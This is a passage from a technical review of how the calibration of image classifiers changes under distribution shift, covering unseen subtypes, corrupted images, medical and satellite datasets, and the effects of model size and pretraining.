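Abe and colleagues also examined disagreement among ensemble members, which is supposed to make ensembles less confident. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but mainly because each member was less certain there. Among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly the same for in-distribution and shifted images.

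They accept that an ensemble is better than its members. Their results suggest that a larger network can have the same advantage if it performs as well as the ensemble on in-distribution data, but adding filters alone does not ensure this.

### Unfamiliar subtypes of known categories

A model may be tested on photographs of a bird species that was absent from training. Unlike corrupted photographs, these may be perfectly clear, and "bird" is still the right answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a test with unseen subtypes in an appendix to their 2019 paper, where they measured only accuracy. *BREEDS* (2020) then divided ImageNet classes into benchmarks with different subtypes in training and testing. Human volunteers had little trouble with the change, so the unfamiliar images are not inherently harder to classify.

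Su and colleagues measured calibration on two of these benchmarks and three other datasets. In each, a network learns broad categories from images of some subtypes, and the test covers both these seen subtypes and unseen ones:

- ImageNet-25 has 25 categories, such as dog, fish and building, with 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subtypes.
- Living-17 and Nonliving-26, the sets from *BREEDS*, have two seen and two unseen subtypes per category.
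- The iNaturalist set has 25 biological orders, with 3,427 seen and 3,427 unseen species.
- CIFAR-100 has 20 categories, with 60 seen and 40 unseen subtypes.

They trained five network designs from scratch, from AlexNet to a Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. They used only AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 because its images are very small. The table shows results, in percent, for the 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer ResNet on the other datasets.

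| Test set | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Across all designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on the first four sets and by 7 to 13 on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all sets. ECE was 2 to 22 points on seen subtypes and 9 to 46 on unseen ones.

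The choice of bins does not explain these increases. Switching to bins with equal numbers of predictions changed them by at most 0.7 points, and NLL and the Brier score also got worse in all 22 combinations of network and dataset. Each result comes from one training run, but a check with different starting weights gave similar gaps.

The larger and newer networks did not stay better calibrated under the shift. Su and colleagues trained both ResNets on four datasets, and ECE rose by 0.1 to 2.1 points more in the 50-layer version than in the 18-layer one. The Vision Transformer had the largest increase on ImageNet-25 and Living-17. It was also less accurate than the ResNets on seen subtypes, so its design may have needed more training images.

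Confidence also became less useful for picking out errors. A randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on seen subtypes of ImageNet-25, but 78% of the time on unseen subtypes. A hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a physician would therefore miss more of the mistakes, even if it corrected the model's average confidence.

### Categories with few training subtypes

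The averages combine very different results for different categories. In ImageNet-25, the network learned "dog" from 117 subtypes, and on unseen dogs its accuracy was 96% and its ECE 2.2 points. It learned "big cat" from only three, and on unseen big cats its accuracy fell from 96% to 5% and its ECE rose from 2 to 81 points. "Cat" is a separate category, so the network may have classified most of the unseen big cats as cats with high confidence.

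Over the 25 categories, those with more seen subtypes tended to show less overconfidence on unseen ones, with a rank correlation of −0.82. Categories with many subtypes could differ in other ways, so Su and colleagues also varied the number directly. They trained the 50-layer ResNet on one, two, three or four subtypes per category and kept the number of images per category the same. ECE on unseen subtypes rose by 31 points with one training subtype per category and by 23 points with four.

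More varied training data thus improved calibration without increasing the amount of data. Calibration improved because the network's accuracy on unseen subtypes rose more than its confidence. Accuracy rose from 26% to 46%, while the reported ECEs imply that mean confidence rose from about 59% to 72%.

This is relevant to large pretrained models because their training data usually cover many more subtypes than a single task does. However, the experiment used at most four subtypes per category, so it provides little evidence about the effect of thousands.

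### Visible damage and unfamiliar content compared

A shift that lowers accuracy more usually lowers confidence more too, so corruption and unseen subtypes can be compared only when they lower accuracy by the same amount. Su and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to the test images of seen subtypes. For each type, they estimated the severity at which the 50-layer ResNet lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subtypes, and then how much confidence it lost at that severity.

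| Test set | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On every dataset, image corruption lowered the network's confidence more than unseen subtypes did, but still left it overconfident. On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by about 30 points in both cases, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 12 points under corruption and 19 on unseen subtypes. The 2019 benchmark tests corruption, to which confidence responds comparatively well, so its results may understate overconfidence on clear images of unfamiliar things.

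The comparison is best supported on ImageNet-25, where 14 of the 15 corruption types could be matched. Only three could be matched on iNaturalist, because most types, even at the lowest severity, reduced accuracy more than the unseen species did.

One likely cause is that training a network only on broad categories does not require it to separate their subtypes. Su and colleagues measured how far the network's internal features for each image lay from the nearest known category. By this measure, unseen subtypes looked slightly less novel than seen ones. Confidence separated the two groups better, but not well. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of the seen images caught only 12% to 16% of the unseen ones on ImageNet-25, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, and 6% on iNaturalist.

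### Recalibration on seen subtypes

Su and colleagues then recalibrated the networks with held-out images of seen subtypes. They used temperature scaling and vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts the score of each class separately. The table gives the ECE of the 50-layer ResNet on unseen subtypes.

| Test set | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
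| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNaturalist | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE on unseen subtypes by between 18% and 57%, but ECE there remained far above the 1.4 to 2.2 points measured on seen subtypes after the same correction. Vector scaling did better than temperature scaling only on ImageNet-25. On the other three sets, it was worse even on seen subtypes, which suggests that it overfitted the held-out images.

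For comparison, the researchers also fitted a temperature on the unseen subtypes, using the correct labels. It was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the seen subtypes, and it reduced ECE on the unseen ones to between 2 and 5 points. A single temperature can therefore correct most of the overconfidence on unseen subtypes. But the same temperature raised ECE on seen subtypes to about 10 points, so a developer would need to know which images show unseen subtypes before applying it, and the detection scores were too weak for that.

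### A pretrained network on unseen subtypes

On ImageNet-25, Su and colleagues also tested a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They kept its weights fixed and trained a new output layer for the 25 categories. The unseen subtypes are not among the 1,000 classes, so they were new to this network too.

| Change from seen to unseen subtypes | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
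|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence lost | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE | 19.2 | 12.8 |

Pretraining removed a third of the rise in ECE. About half of this improvement came from the larger fall in confidence, and most of the rest from the smaller loss of accuracy. The pretrained features also separated seen and unseen subtypes better, placing an image of an unseen subtype farther from the known categories than an image of a seen one in 75% of random pairs, up from 45% without pretraining. This fits the argument that pretrained features can distinguish groups that a single task would merge. But most of the rise in ECE remained, so distinguishing the groups isn't enough to produce the right confidence.

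On corrupted images, pretraining had the opposite effect and made confidence follow accuracy less closely. The network trained from scratch lost 0.76 points of confidence for each point of accuracy lost, and the pretrained one lost 0.56. The matched comparison above gives a ratio of about 0.6 for the network trained from scratch, rather than 0.76, presumably because the two calculations average over corruptions differently.

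Both networks have the same architecture, so size cannot explain the difference between them, but the pretrained one learned from more images and finer labels. In a separate experiment without outside data, Su and colleagues trained networks to classify the seen subtypes, then froze the weights and trained an output layer for the broad categories. For the 50-layer ResNet, this changed the rise in ECE by less than half a point on Living-17 and Nonliving-26. Finer labels alone therefore seem to have little effect, so the additional images and classes are a more likely cause.

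This result comes from one dataset and one network, pretrained on about 1.3 million photographs. Su and colleagues write that foundation models, which developers pretrain on far broader data for many uses, are still untested under this shift. Such a test would be harder to set up, because pretraining images from across the web probably include many of the 3,872 subtypes that were new to the networks here.

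## Comparisons across generations of image models

Su and colleagues tested a single pretrained network. Other researchers have downloaded many trained models and run them on the same images, which takes much less computation than training large networks. Minderer and colleagues (2021) compared the largest collection of models, and Hekler and colleagues (2025) compared newer ones. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues made a similar comparison for satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). The three groups disagree about which models keep their calibration best.

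### Model families and sizes

The measurements that Minderer and colleagues released cover 180 models from 16 families, tested on ImageNet and 78 shifted versions of it. A family is a set of networks with the same basic design and training method but different sizes. The paper itself concentrates on 28 networks from eight families, including these five:

- BiT is a ResNet pretrained on large labelled collections. Its versions have 25.5 to 937 million parameters.
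- Vision Transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and relates them to each other through attention. It has 87 to 633 million parameters.
- MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses neither convolution nor attention. It has 60 to 590 million parameters.
- ResNeXt-WSL is a convolutional network that learned from the hashtags on social media images. It has 88 to 829 million parameters.
- SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained without labels. It has 26 to 384 million parameters.

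These networks were all last trained on ImageNet. A sixth family, CLIP, was trained to match images with text. It classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, so it needs no ImageNet training.

The shifted test sets consist of 75 sets of corrupted images and three sets of natural images. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network misclassified.

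On clean images, BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks from the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues. Minderer and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to remove differences in average confidence. After scaling, the larger networks in almost every family had slightly higher ECE but lower classification error. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, in which both measures improved with size.

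Size did not explain the differences in calibration between families. At any accuracy, ViT networks were better calibrated than BiT networks. Smaller BiT networks had lower ECE than larger ones but were also less accurate, so BiT did not match ViT on both measures at any size.

After temperature scaling removed the initial differences in confidence, ECE still rose under corruption in every model family. It rose most slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. In most families, it also rose more slowly for larger networks than for smaller ones. The larger networks in those families were worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated at high corruption severities.

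The larger networks also lost less accuracy under corruption, so their confidence needed to fall less to match their accuracy. Across the test sets, ECE rose with classification error in every family, and for some families the relation was close to a smooth power law. Large networks may therefore be better calibrated under shift partly because they are more accurate, though users benefit whatever the cause.

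Networks that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on clean ImageNet images generally kept that position on the other three sets, which contain natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean data was a poor predictor of calibration under shift, but they compared training and recalibration methods, while this study compared model families.

### Accuracy and calibration in selective prediction

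Within most model families, a user has to choose between a more accurate network and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared the two in selective prediction, where the user rejects the predictions with the lowest confidence. They assigned a fixed penalty to each rejection and another to each accepted prediction that was wrong.

The largest BiT network's classification error was 8 percentage points lower than the smallest one's, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. At rejection rates up to 70%, the larger network had the lower total penalty for every per-mistake penalty tested.

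The other families showed the same pattern. The larger of two ViT networks had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7 points, while the smaller had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0 points. If the user accepts every prediction, the larger network makes 76 fewer mistakes per 1,000 images. A ResNeXt-WSL network that was 3 points more accurate than a ViT network had a lower penalty in most settings, even though its ECE was 3 points worse.

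Calibration has little effect on this test, though. Once the user has fixed the rejection rate, only the order of the confidences determines which predictions to reject. Lowering every confidence while keeping their order would change ECE but not the cost.

Calibration matters more when the user sets a threshold on the confidence itself. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a rejection, the user should reject every prediction with a confidence below 0.9. With an overconfident network, this rule would reject too few predictions. The comparison therefore shows that the more accurate network is better at a fixed rejection rate, but it doesn't show that users can ignore calibration when choosing a threshold.

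### Underconfidence in recent networks

Hekler and colleagues compared six networks, which they divided into an older and a more recent group:

| Network | Group | Main operation | Pretraining before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolution | None |
| Swin Transformer | Older | Attention | None |
| ViT | Older | Attention | Larger ImageNet collection |
| ConvNeXt | Recent | Convolution | Larger ImageNet collection |
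| BEiT | Recent | Attention | Larger collection, first by filling in hidden parts of images |
| EVA | Recent | Attention | Larger collection, by filling in hidden parts of images |

The larger ImageNet collection has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes.

Each network was tested on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet: 19 types of corruption at five severities, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. On the original test images, the more accurate networks tended to have higher expected calibration error (ECE). ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The recent networks were underconfident.

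On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The groups also diverged under corruption, where ECE fell for the recent networks even as their accuracy dropped.

A falling ECE does not mean that the recent networks were better calibrated than the older ones on the shifted images. By the ranges above, ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2 was between 0.057 and 0.072 and ViT's was between 0.054 and 0.089, so either network could have had the lower ECE. A falling ECE also does not show that confidence followed accuracy more closely, since initial underconfidence can offset the effect of a shift.

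Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. It was strongly underconfident on clean images, and its raw ECE fell under corruption. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption severity, as it did for every other family.

It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class to slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all classes. Minderer and colleagues trained copies of one EfficientNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

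Underconfidence doesn't fully explain the recent networks' advantage in Hekler and colleagues' study, because they still had lower ECE than the older networks under severe shift after recalibration on clean images.

### Four biomedical datasets

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, about 5,600 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 images of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans.

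The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the Transformers on all four medical datasets. Their generation mattered less than it had on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because these have a standard layout and differ in fine local detail, but they did not test this explanation.

For the skin images, they also added 15 types of corruption, some specific to medicine, such as black corners. ECE now rose with classification error for all four networks, including the two recent ones. It rose least for BEiT, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under shift.

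They conclude that the recent networks' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly from pretraining on large numbers of similar images, and not from their designs. Alternatively, fine-tuning on medical images may have removed the initial underconfidence, leaving nothing to offset the shift.

### Networks matched in size and accuracy

Most comparisons of convolutional networks with Transformers use ResNet, a design from 2015, and ViTs trained with newer methods. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, consider this unfair to convolutional networks. They instead compared a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters to a ViT with 87 million. Both were pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, and each classified 85.5% of ImageNet test images correctly.

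ConvNeXt was better calibrated than the other model on ImageNet, and the two were close on ImageNet-R. ConvNeXt also had the lower ECE in most comparisons at other sizes. This contradicts the finding by Minderer and colleagues that non-convolutional families are better calibrated. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the difference to the older convolutional networks in that study.

Vishniakov and colleagues' result also reverses the order that Hekler and colleagues found on clean images, where ViT's ECE was less than half of ConvNeXt's. The two studies' ViTs have the same architecture, but Vishniakov and colleagues used a version trained with an improved recipe, which was 3.7 points more accurate. The ConvNeXt networks were much closer in accuracy, at 85.5% and 86.2%. The training recipe is therefore a likely reason for the reversal.

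Vishniakov and colleagues also tested CLIP versions of both designs, trained on 400 million captioned images. These were overconfident on both test sets, while the versions trained on class labels were slightly underconfident. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP networks were more accurate but had higher ECE.

Broad pretraining thus improved accuracy on drawings and cartoons but not calibration. However, the CLIP networks were not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the networks being compared differ in fine-tuning as well as in training data and training objective. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but they used OpenAI's networks, whereas Vishniakov and colleagues used an open reproduction.

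### Encoders pretrained on satellite images

Satellite images allow a more direct test of whether pretraining on similar data helps. Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters with no pretraining. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a linear output layer on each classification task.

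The study used four datasets of labelled scenes, with between 10 and 45 classes, and added clouds with shadows, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five severities. On undamaged images, the satellite encoders had a mean accuracy of 84.7% and a mean ECE of 0.034. The encoders pretrained on photographs had 83.9% and 0.038. The random encoder was less accurate, at 73.9%, but almost as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.039.

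All the encoders became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased. The table shows mean ECE for the two pretrained groups.

| Damage | Pretraining images | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | Satellite | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Clouds | Photographs | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | Satellite | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | Photographs | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
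| Motion blur | Satellite | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur | Photographs | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The satellite group had the higher ECE in all 15 combinations of damage and severity. Its accuracy was only slightly lower on average, so most of the difference probably comes from higher confidence.

The additional colour bands that only some satellite encoders could use don't explain the result. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same red, green and blue channels, ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group.

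The most heavily damaged images left little to recognise, and mean accuracy over all 16 encoders fell to 15% at the highest cloud severity and 8% at the highest noise level. Motion blur was milder, with 66% accuracy at severity 3, but the satellite group still had more than twice the ECE of the photograph group at that severity.

Calibration on undamaged images barely predicted calibration under clouds. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between undamaged images and cloud severity 3 was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for ECE. Each value is uncertain because it is based on 16 encoders, but the correlation fell as severity increased for all three kinds of damage.

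Swin, an encoder pretrained on photographs, had the highest ECE of the 16 models on undamaged images (0.064) but the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images raised its ECE under clouds by about 0.07, which suggests that Swin was underconfident before scaling. Its ECE was still the lowest after this increase, so underconfidence explains only part of its lead.

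The study includes three pairs of encoders that differ mainly in size. At severity 3, their ECE was:

| Smaller and larger encoder | Clouds | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.56 → 0.44 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| ViT-B and ViT-L | 0.28 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.06 → 0.04 |
| OLMo-Tiny and OLMo-Base | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.15 → 0.21 |

The larger ResNet and ViT were generally better calibrated at this severity, as Minderer and colleagues had found. In OLMo, a family of satellite-image encoders, the larger encoder was worse calibrated under all three kinds of damage. MobileNetV3, which has about 4 million parameters and was pretrained on photographs, had lower ECE at severity 3 than the satellite group's average for every kind of damage. So a large encoder pretrained on images from the same domain is not always better calibrated under shift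 than a small one pretrained on images from another domain.

### Features that change little under damage

Lehmann and colleagues looked for a cause in the encoders' features. They measured how similar the arrangement of a set of images in feature space was before and after the images were damaged, where a score of 1 means the arrangement didn't change. The mean score was 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for those pretrained on photographs.

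If damage to an image barely changes its features, the output layer receives nearly the same input as before, and its confidence stays about as high. This stability would be harmless if the features still identified the right class, but the satellite encoders lost as much accuracy as the others. About 14% of their test images had strongly displaced features and a wrong prediction with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the photograph group.

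These are correlations across a small set of encoders. Panopticon, a satellite encoder designed to work with any sensor, is a clear exception because it had stable features but the smallest share of confident mistakes of this kind. Lehmann and colleagues regard the mechanism as a hypothesis.

They also used five other datasets to train output layers that assign a class to every pixel. Between undamaged images and those with the strongest motion blur, ECE grew by an average factor of 4.75 for satellite encoders and 3.47 for the others, although accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups. Under sensor noise, the factors were 8.30 and 7.34.

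Common corrections did not fix the miscalibration. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling barely changed the satellite group's mean ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403, and an ensemble of five output layers helped only some encoders. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on undamaged images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

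Selective prediction also stopped working under heavy damage. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on undamaged images, but the gain fell to about zero on heavily damaged ones. Mistakes no longer had lower confidence than correct predictions, so changing the threshold would not have helped much either.

All encoder weights stayed fixed in these experiments, and the damage was simulated. Fine-tuning the whole network could change the results.

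### Where the comparisons conflict

The conflict over whether ECE rises or falls under shift is the easiest to resolve. ECE fell for the recent networks that Hekler and colleagues tested because those networks were underconfident before the shift, unlike most of the models in the other two studies.

Minderer and colleagues found that calibration on clean data was a good guide to calibration under shift, but Lehmann and colleagues found it a poor one. This conflict is harder to resolve, though one possible reason is that the first study compared a wider range of models. Its ImageNet families ran from AlexNet to far more accurate networks, while the pretrained satellite and photograph encoders in the second had similar accuracy and ECE on undamaged images, so their ranking could easily change under heavy damage.

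The best architecture also varied between studies. ViT and MLP-Mixer did best in 2021, convolutional networks did best on medical images, and ConvNeXt did better than an equally accurate ViT. On satellite images, the best encoder depended on the type of corruption. Swin did best under clouds at severity 2 and above but was average under motion blur.

The satellite results do not fit Hekler and colleagues' explanation that pretraining on similar images made recent networks robust, because the encoders pretrained on the most similar images were the more overconfident group. Minderer and colleagues also found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on the calibration of BiT networks on clean images.

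### Why existing models cannot separate the causes

Each model combines a size, an architecture, a pretraining dataset and a training recipe. The 180 models in the 2021 data come from only 16 families, and members of a family share most of these properties. Testing more sizes of ViT would add evidence about the effect of size, but not about whether ViT differs from BiT because of attention or because of its training recipe.

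Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection cannot by itself explain how the recent networks behaved in Hekler and colleagues' study, because ViT also had this pretraining and behaved like the older networks. Architecture alone doesn't explain it either, since the recent networks include ConvNeXt, which uses convolution, and BEiT and EVA, which use attention. Size is also an unlikely cause, because the study used the small version of EVA and the larger base version of ViT.

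The remaining candidate explanations are regularisation, altered training images and other details of training, possibly in combination with pretraining. Hekler and colleagues list these factors but could not separate their effects without training new networks.

Minderer and colleagues took the differences between families as a sign that architecture is important. But in their own data, SimCLR networks were worse calibrated than BiT networks at the same accuracy. Both are ResNets, so the way they learned probably accounts for much of the difference.

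The satellite comparison has the same weakness. Pretraining on photographs often uses blurred and recoloured copies of the images, while pretraining on satellite images relies mostly on cropping, flipping and hiding parts of them. The photograph encoders may have performed better on damaged images because their pretraining included similar damage. The two groups also differ in architecture and size. To isolate the effect of the pretraining images, researchers would have to train the same encoder on each collection with the same alterations.

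## Experiments that separate model size from pretraining

To separate size from pretraining, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones on the same eight tasks. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks of different sizes in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2025). Minderer and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the amount of pretraining.

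### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues used no artificial corruption. In each task, the shifted images come from a different real source or show different content:

| Task | Classes | Change from training to shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 | Unseen subtypes of animals |
| Entity-30 | 30 | Unseen subtypes of animals and objects |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | New camera locations |
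| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs to clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Another hospital's scanners and patients |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Other countries and equipment |
| Mammograms | 4 | Other scanner models |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospitals that stain tissue differently |

The training sets range from about 35,000 retinal photographs to 272,000 tissue images.

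For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from scratch: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-Base. They also fine-tuned four pretrained image encoders. CLIP and SigLIP had learned to match images with text, MAE to fill in hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 to extract general features without labels. For the four medical tasks, they added BioMedCLIP, which had learned from 15 million captioned biomedical images.

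The study trained every network with each of five loss functions, giving 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones, or 420 in total. These counts imply only one training run per combination, so chance could affect any single comparison, though it matters less for averages.

### Pretrained networks against networks trained from scratch

The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on the shifted data, whichever recalibration method they received. Roschewitz and colleagues compared them with a strong baseline, the average of the networks trained from scratch after a recalibration method that had worked well under shift. Their advantage over this baseline was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy, but their ECE was lower too.

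One of the five loss functions combined label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions. In networks trained from scratch, it halved ECE on Living-17 and Entity-30 compared with ordinary cross-entropy before recalibration. After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Much of the combined loss's benefit therefore came from lowering confidence overall, which recalibration can also do. Pretraining's advantage remained after recalibration, so pretraining must have done more than lower confidence.

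Averaging three networks in an ensemble improved calibration for both fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch, but the fine-tuned ensembles still had much lower ECE.

Some of the shifted images may resemble images in the encoders' pretraining data. CLIP, for example, was trained on images from across the web, which include many drawings and pictures of animals. This is less of a concern for mammograms from a different scanner, so the medical tasks are better evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar data.

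### The size ablation

The pretrained encoders were also larger than most of the networks trained from scratch. ViT-Base, the architecture of the DINOv2 encoder, has about 87 million parameters, compared with 29 million for ConvNeXt-tiny and 26 million for ResNet-50. To find out whether size explained the difference, Roschewitz and colleagues plotted ECE against model size for the networks trained from scratch and the fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder.

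Among the networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. If size alone explained the pretrained encoders' advantage, the larger networks should have been better calibrated. ViT-Base was better calibrated with DINOv2 pretraining than when trained from scratch, even though its size was the same. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to pretraining.

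They report the direction of this difference but not its size. Su and colleagues' comparison of two ResNets, identical except for pretraining, gives a rough idea of the size. On unseen subtypes, ECE rose a third less in the pretrained model than in the other.

The ViT-Base comparison may overstate the usual benefit of pretraining. Vision Transformers typically need more training images than convolutional networks, so a ViT trained from scratch on tens of thousands of images is a weak baseline. The difference might have been smaller between a pretrained ResNet-50 and one trained from scratch.

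The trend with size is also weaker evidence than the comparison at equal size, because the six networks differ in architecture as well as size. Only ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 share a basic design. Still, the trend agrees with earlier results for networks trained from scratch, in which doubling the width of Ovadia and colleagues' networks did not improve their calibration under medium or strong corruption.

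The ablation contains no small pretrained network, so it leaves open whether size helps once a network has been pretrained.

### One hundred pretrained networks

Naganuma and colleagues tested this with networks of 3 million to 631 million parameters, at a cost of more than 120,000 hours of GPU time. Their main experiments used four datasets whose images fall into several styles or sources, called domains:

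| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domain held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | VOC2007, a photograph collection |

Each network was fine-tuned on all domains but one, and its accuracy and ECE were then measured on the held-out domain. For PACS, this meant training on photographs, cartoons and sketches and testing on art. The learning rate and weight decay were chosen from up to eight and three values respectively, based on accuracy on the training domains, so the held-out images did not influence the choice.

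Larger networks generally had lower ECE on the held-out domain. On PACS, ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling of size lowered it by a similar amount. Computing ECE with bins that held equal numbers of predictions gave nearly the same results.

The trend also appeared on wildlife photographs and on tissue slides from an unseen hospital. The tissue slides provide little evidence about calibration, however, because every network had an accuracy above 90% and an ECE near zero on them.

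VGG networks, an older convolutional design with 133 to 144 million parameters, did not fit the pattern, and neither did MLP-Mixer. In a separate test of three CLIP networks without fine-tuning, ECE rose with the size of the image encoder. Naganuma and colleagues kept the CLIP results separate because CLIP's training images probably include sketches like those in DomainNet. They selected mostly networks pretrained on versions of ImageNet to reduce the risk that a network had already been trained on images like the test data.

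### Why larger pretrained networks had lower ECE

Part of the improvement probably comes from accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy on OfficeHome for three pairs of networks from the same family.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training domains | Art | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 89.0 | 60.5 | 28.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 90.0 | 65.4 | 24.6 |
| ViT-small | 22.1 | 90.2 | 63.9 | 26.3 |
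| ViT-base | 86.6 | 90.9 | 69.9 | 21.0 |
| ConvNeXt-small | 50.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 88.6 | 92.4 | 77.2 | 15.2 |

The larger network in each pair lost about 1 to 5 fewer points of accuracy. A smaller accuracy loss can by itself lower an overconfident network's ECE, even if its confidence responds no better to the shift.

Accuracy did not always rise with size. On VLCS, ResNet-152 was no more accurate than ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-base was slightly less accurate than ConvNeXt-small.

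Naganuma and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which larger pretrained networks may rely more on features that keep their meaning from one domain to the next. Wald and colleagues had linked the use of such features to calibration across several domains. Lower ECE on a new domain fits this idea but doesn't confirm it, since higher accuracy alone could also lower ECE.

### Pretraining data and training recipes

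Naganuma and colleagues also compared ViT and ConvNeXt networks that had the same architecture but were pretrained on different versions of ImageNet. The smallest version has about 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes, and the largest has 14 million in about 22,000 classes. Networks pretrained on more data tended to have lower ECE on the held-out domain.

The number of images and the number of classes grew together, so either could be responsible. Most networks pretrained on the larger versions also had an extra round of training, because they had been fine-tuned on the standard 1,000 classes before Naganuma and colleagues used them.

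How a network had been pretrained mattered as well:

- EfficientNets were poorly calibrated on the new domains. Altered training images or 300 million additional unlabelled images improved their accuracy but did not always lower their ECE.
- Newer training recipes raised the accuracy of ResNets on ImageNet, but three of these recipes did not reliably improve ECE after fine-tuning.
- Among ViTs of the same size, those pretrained with labels did better than those pretrained with MAE or with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

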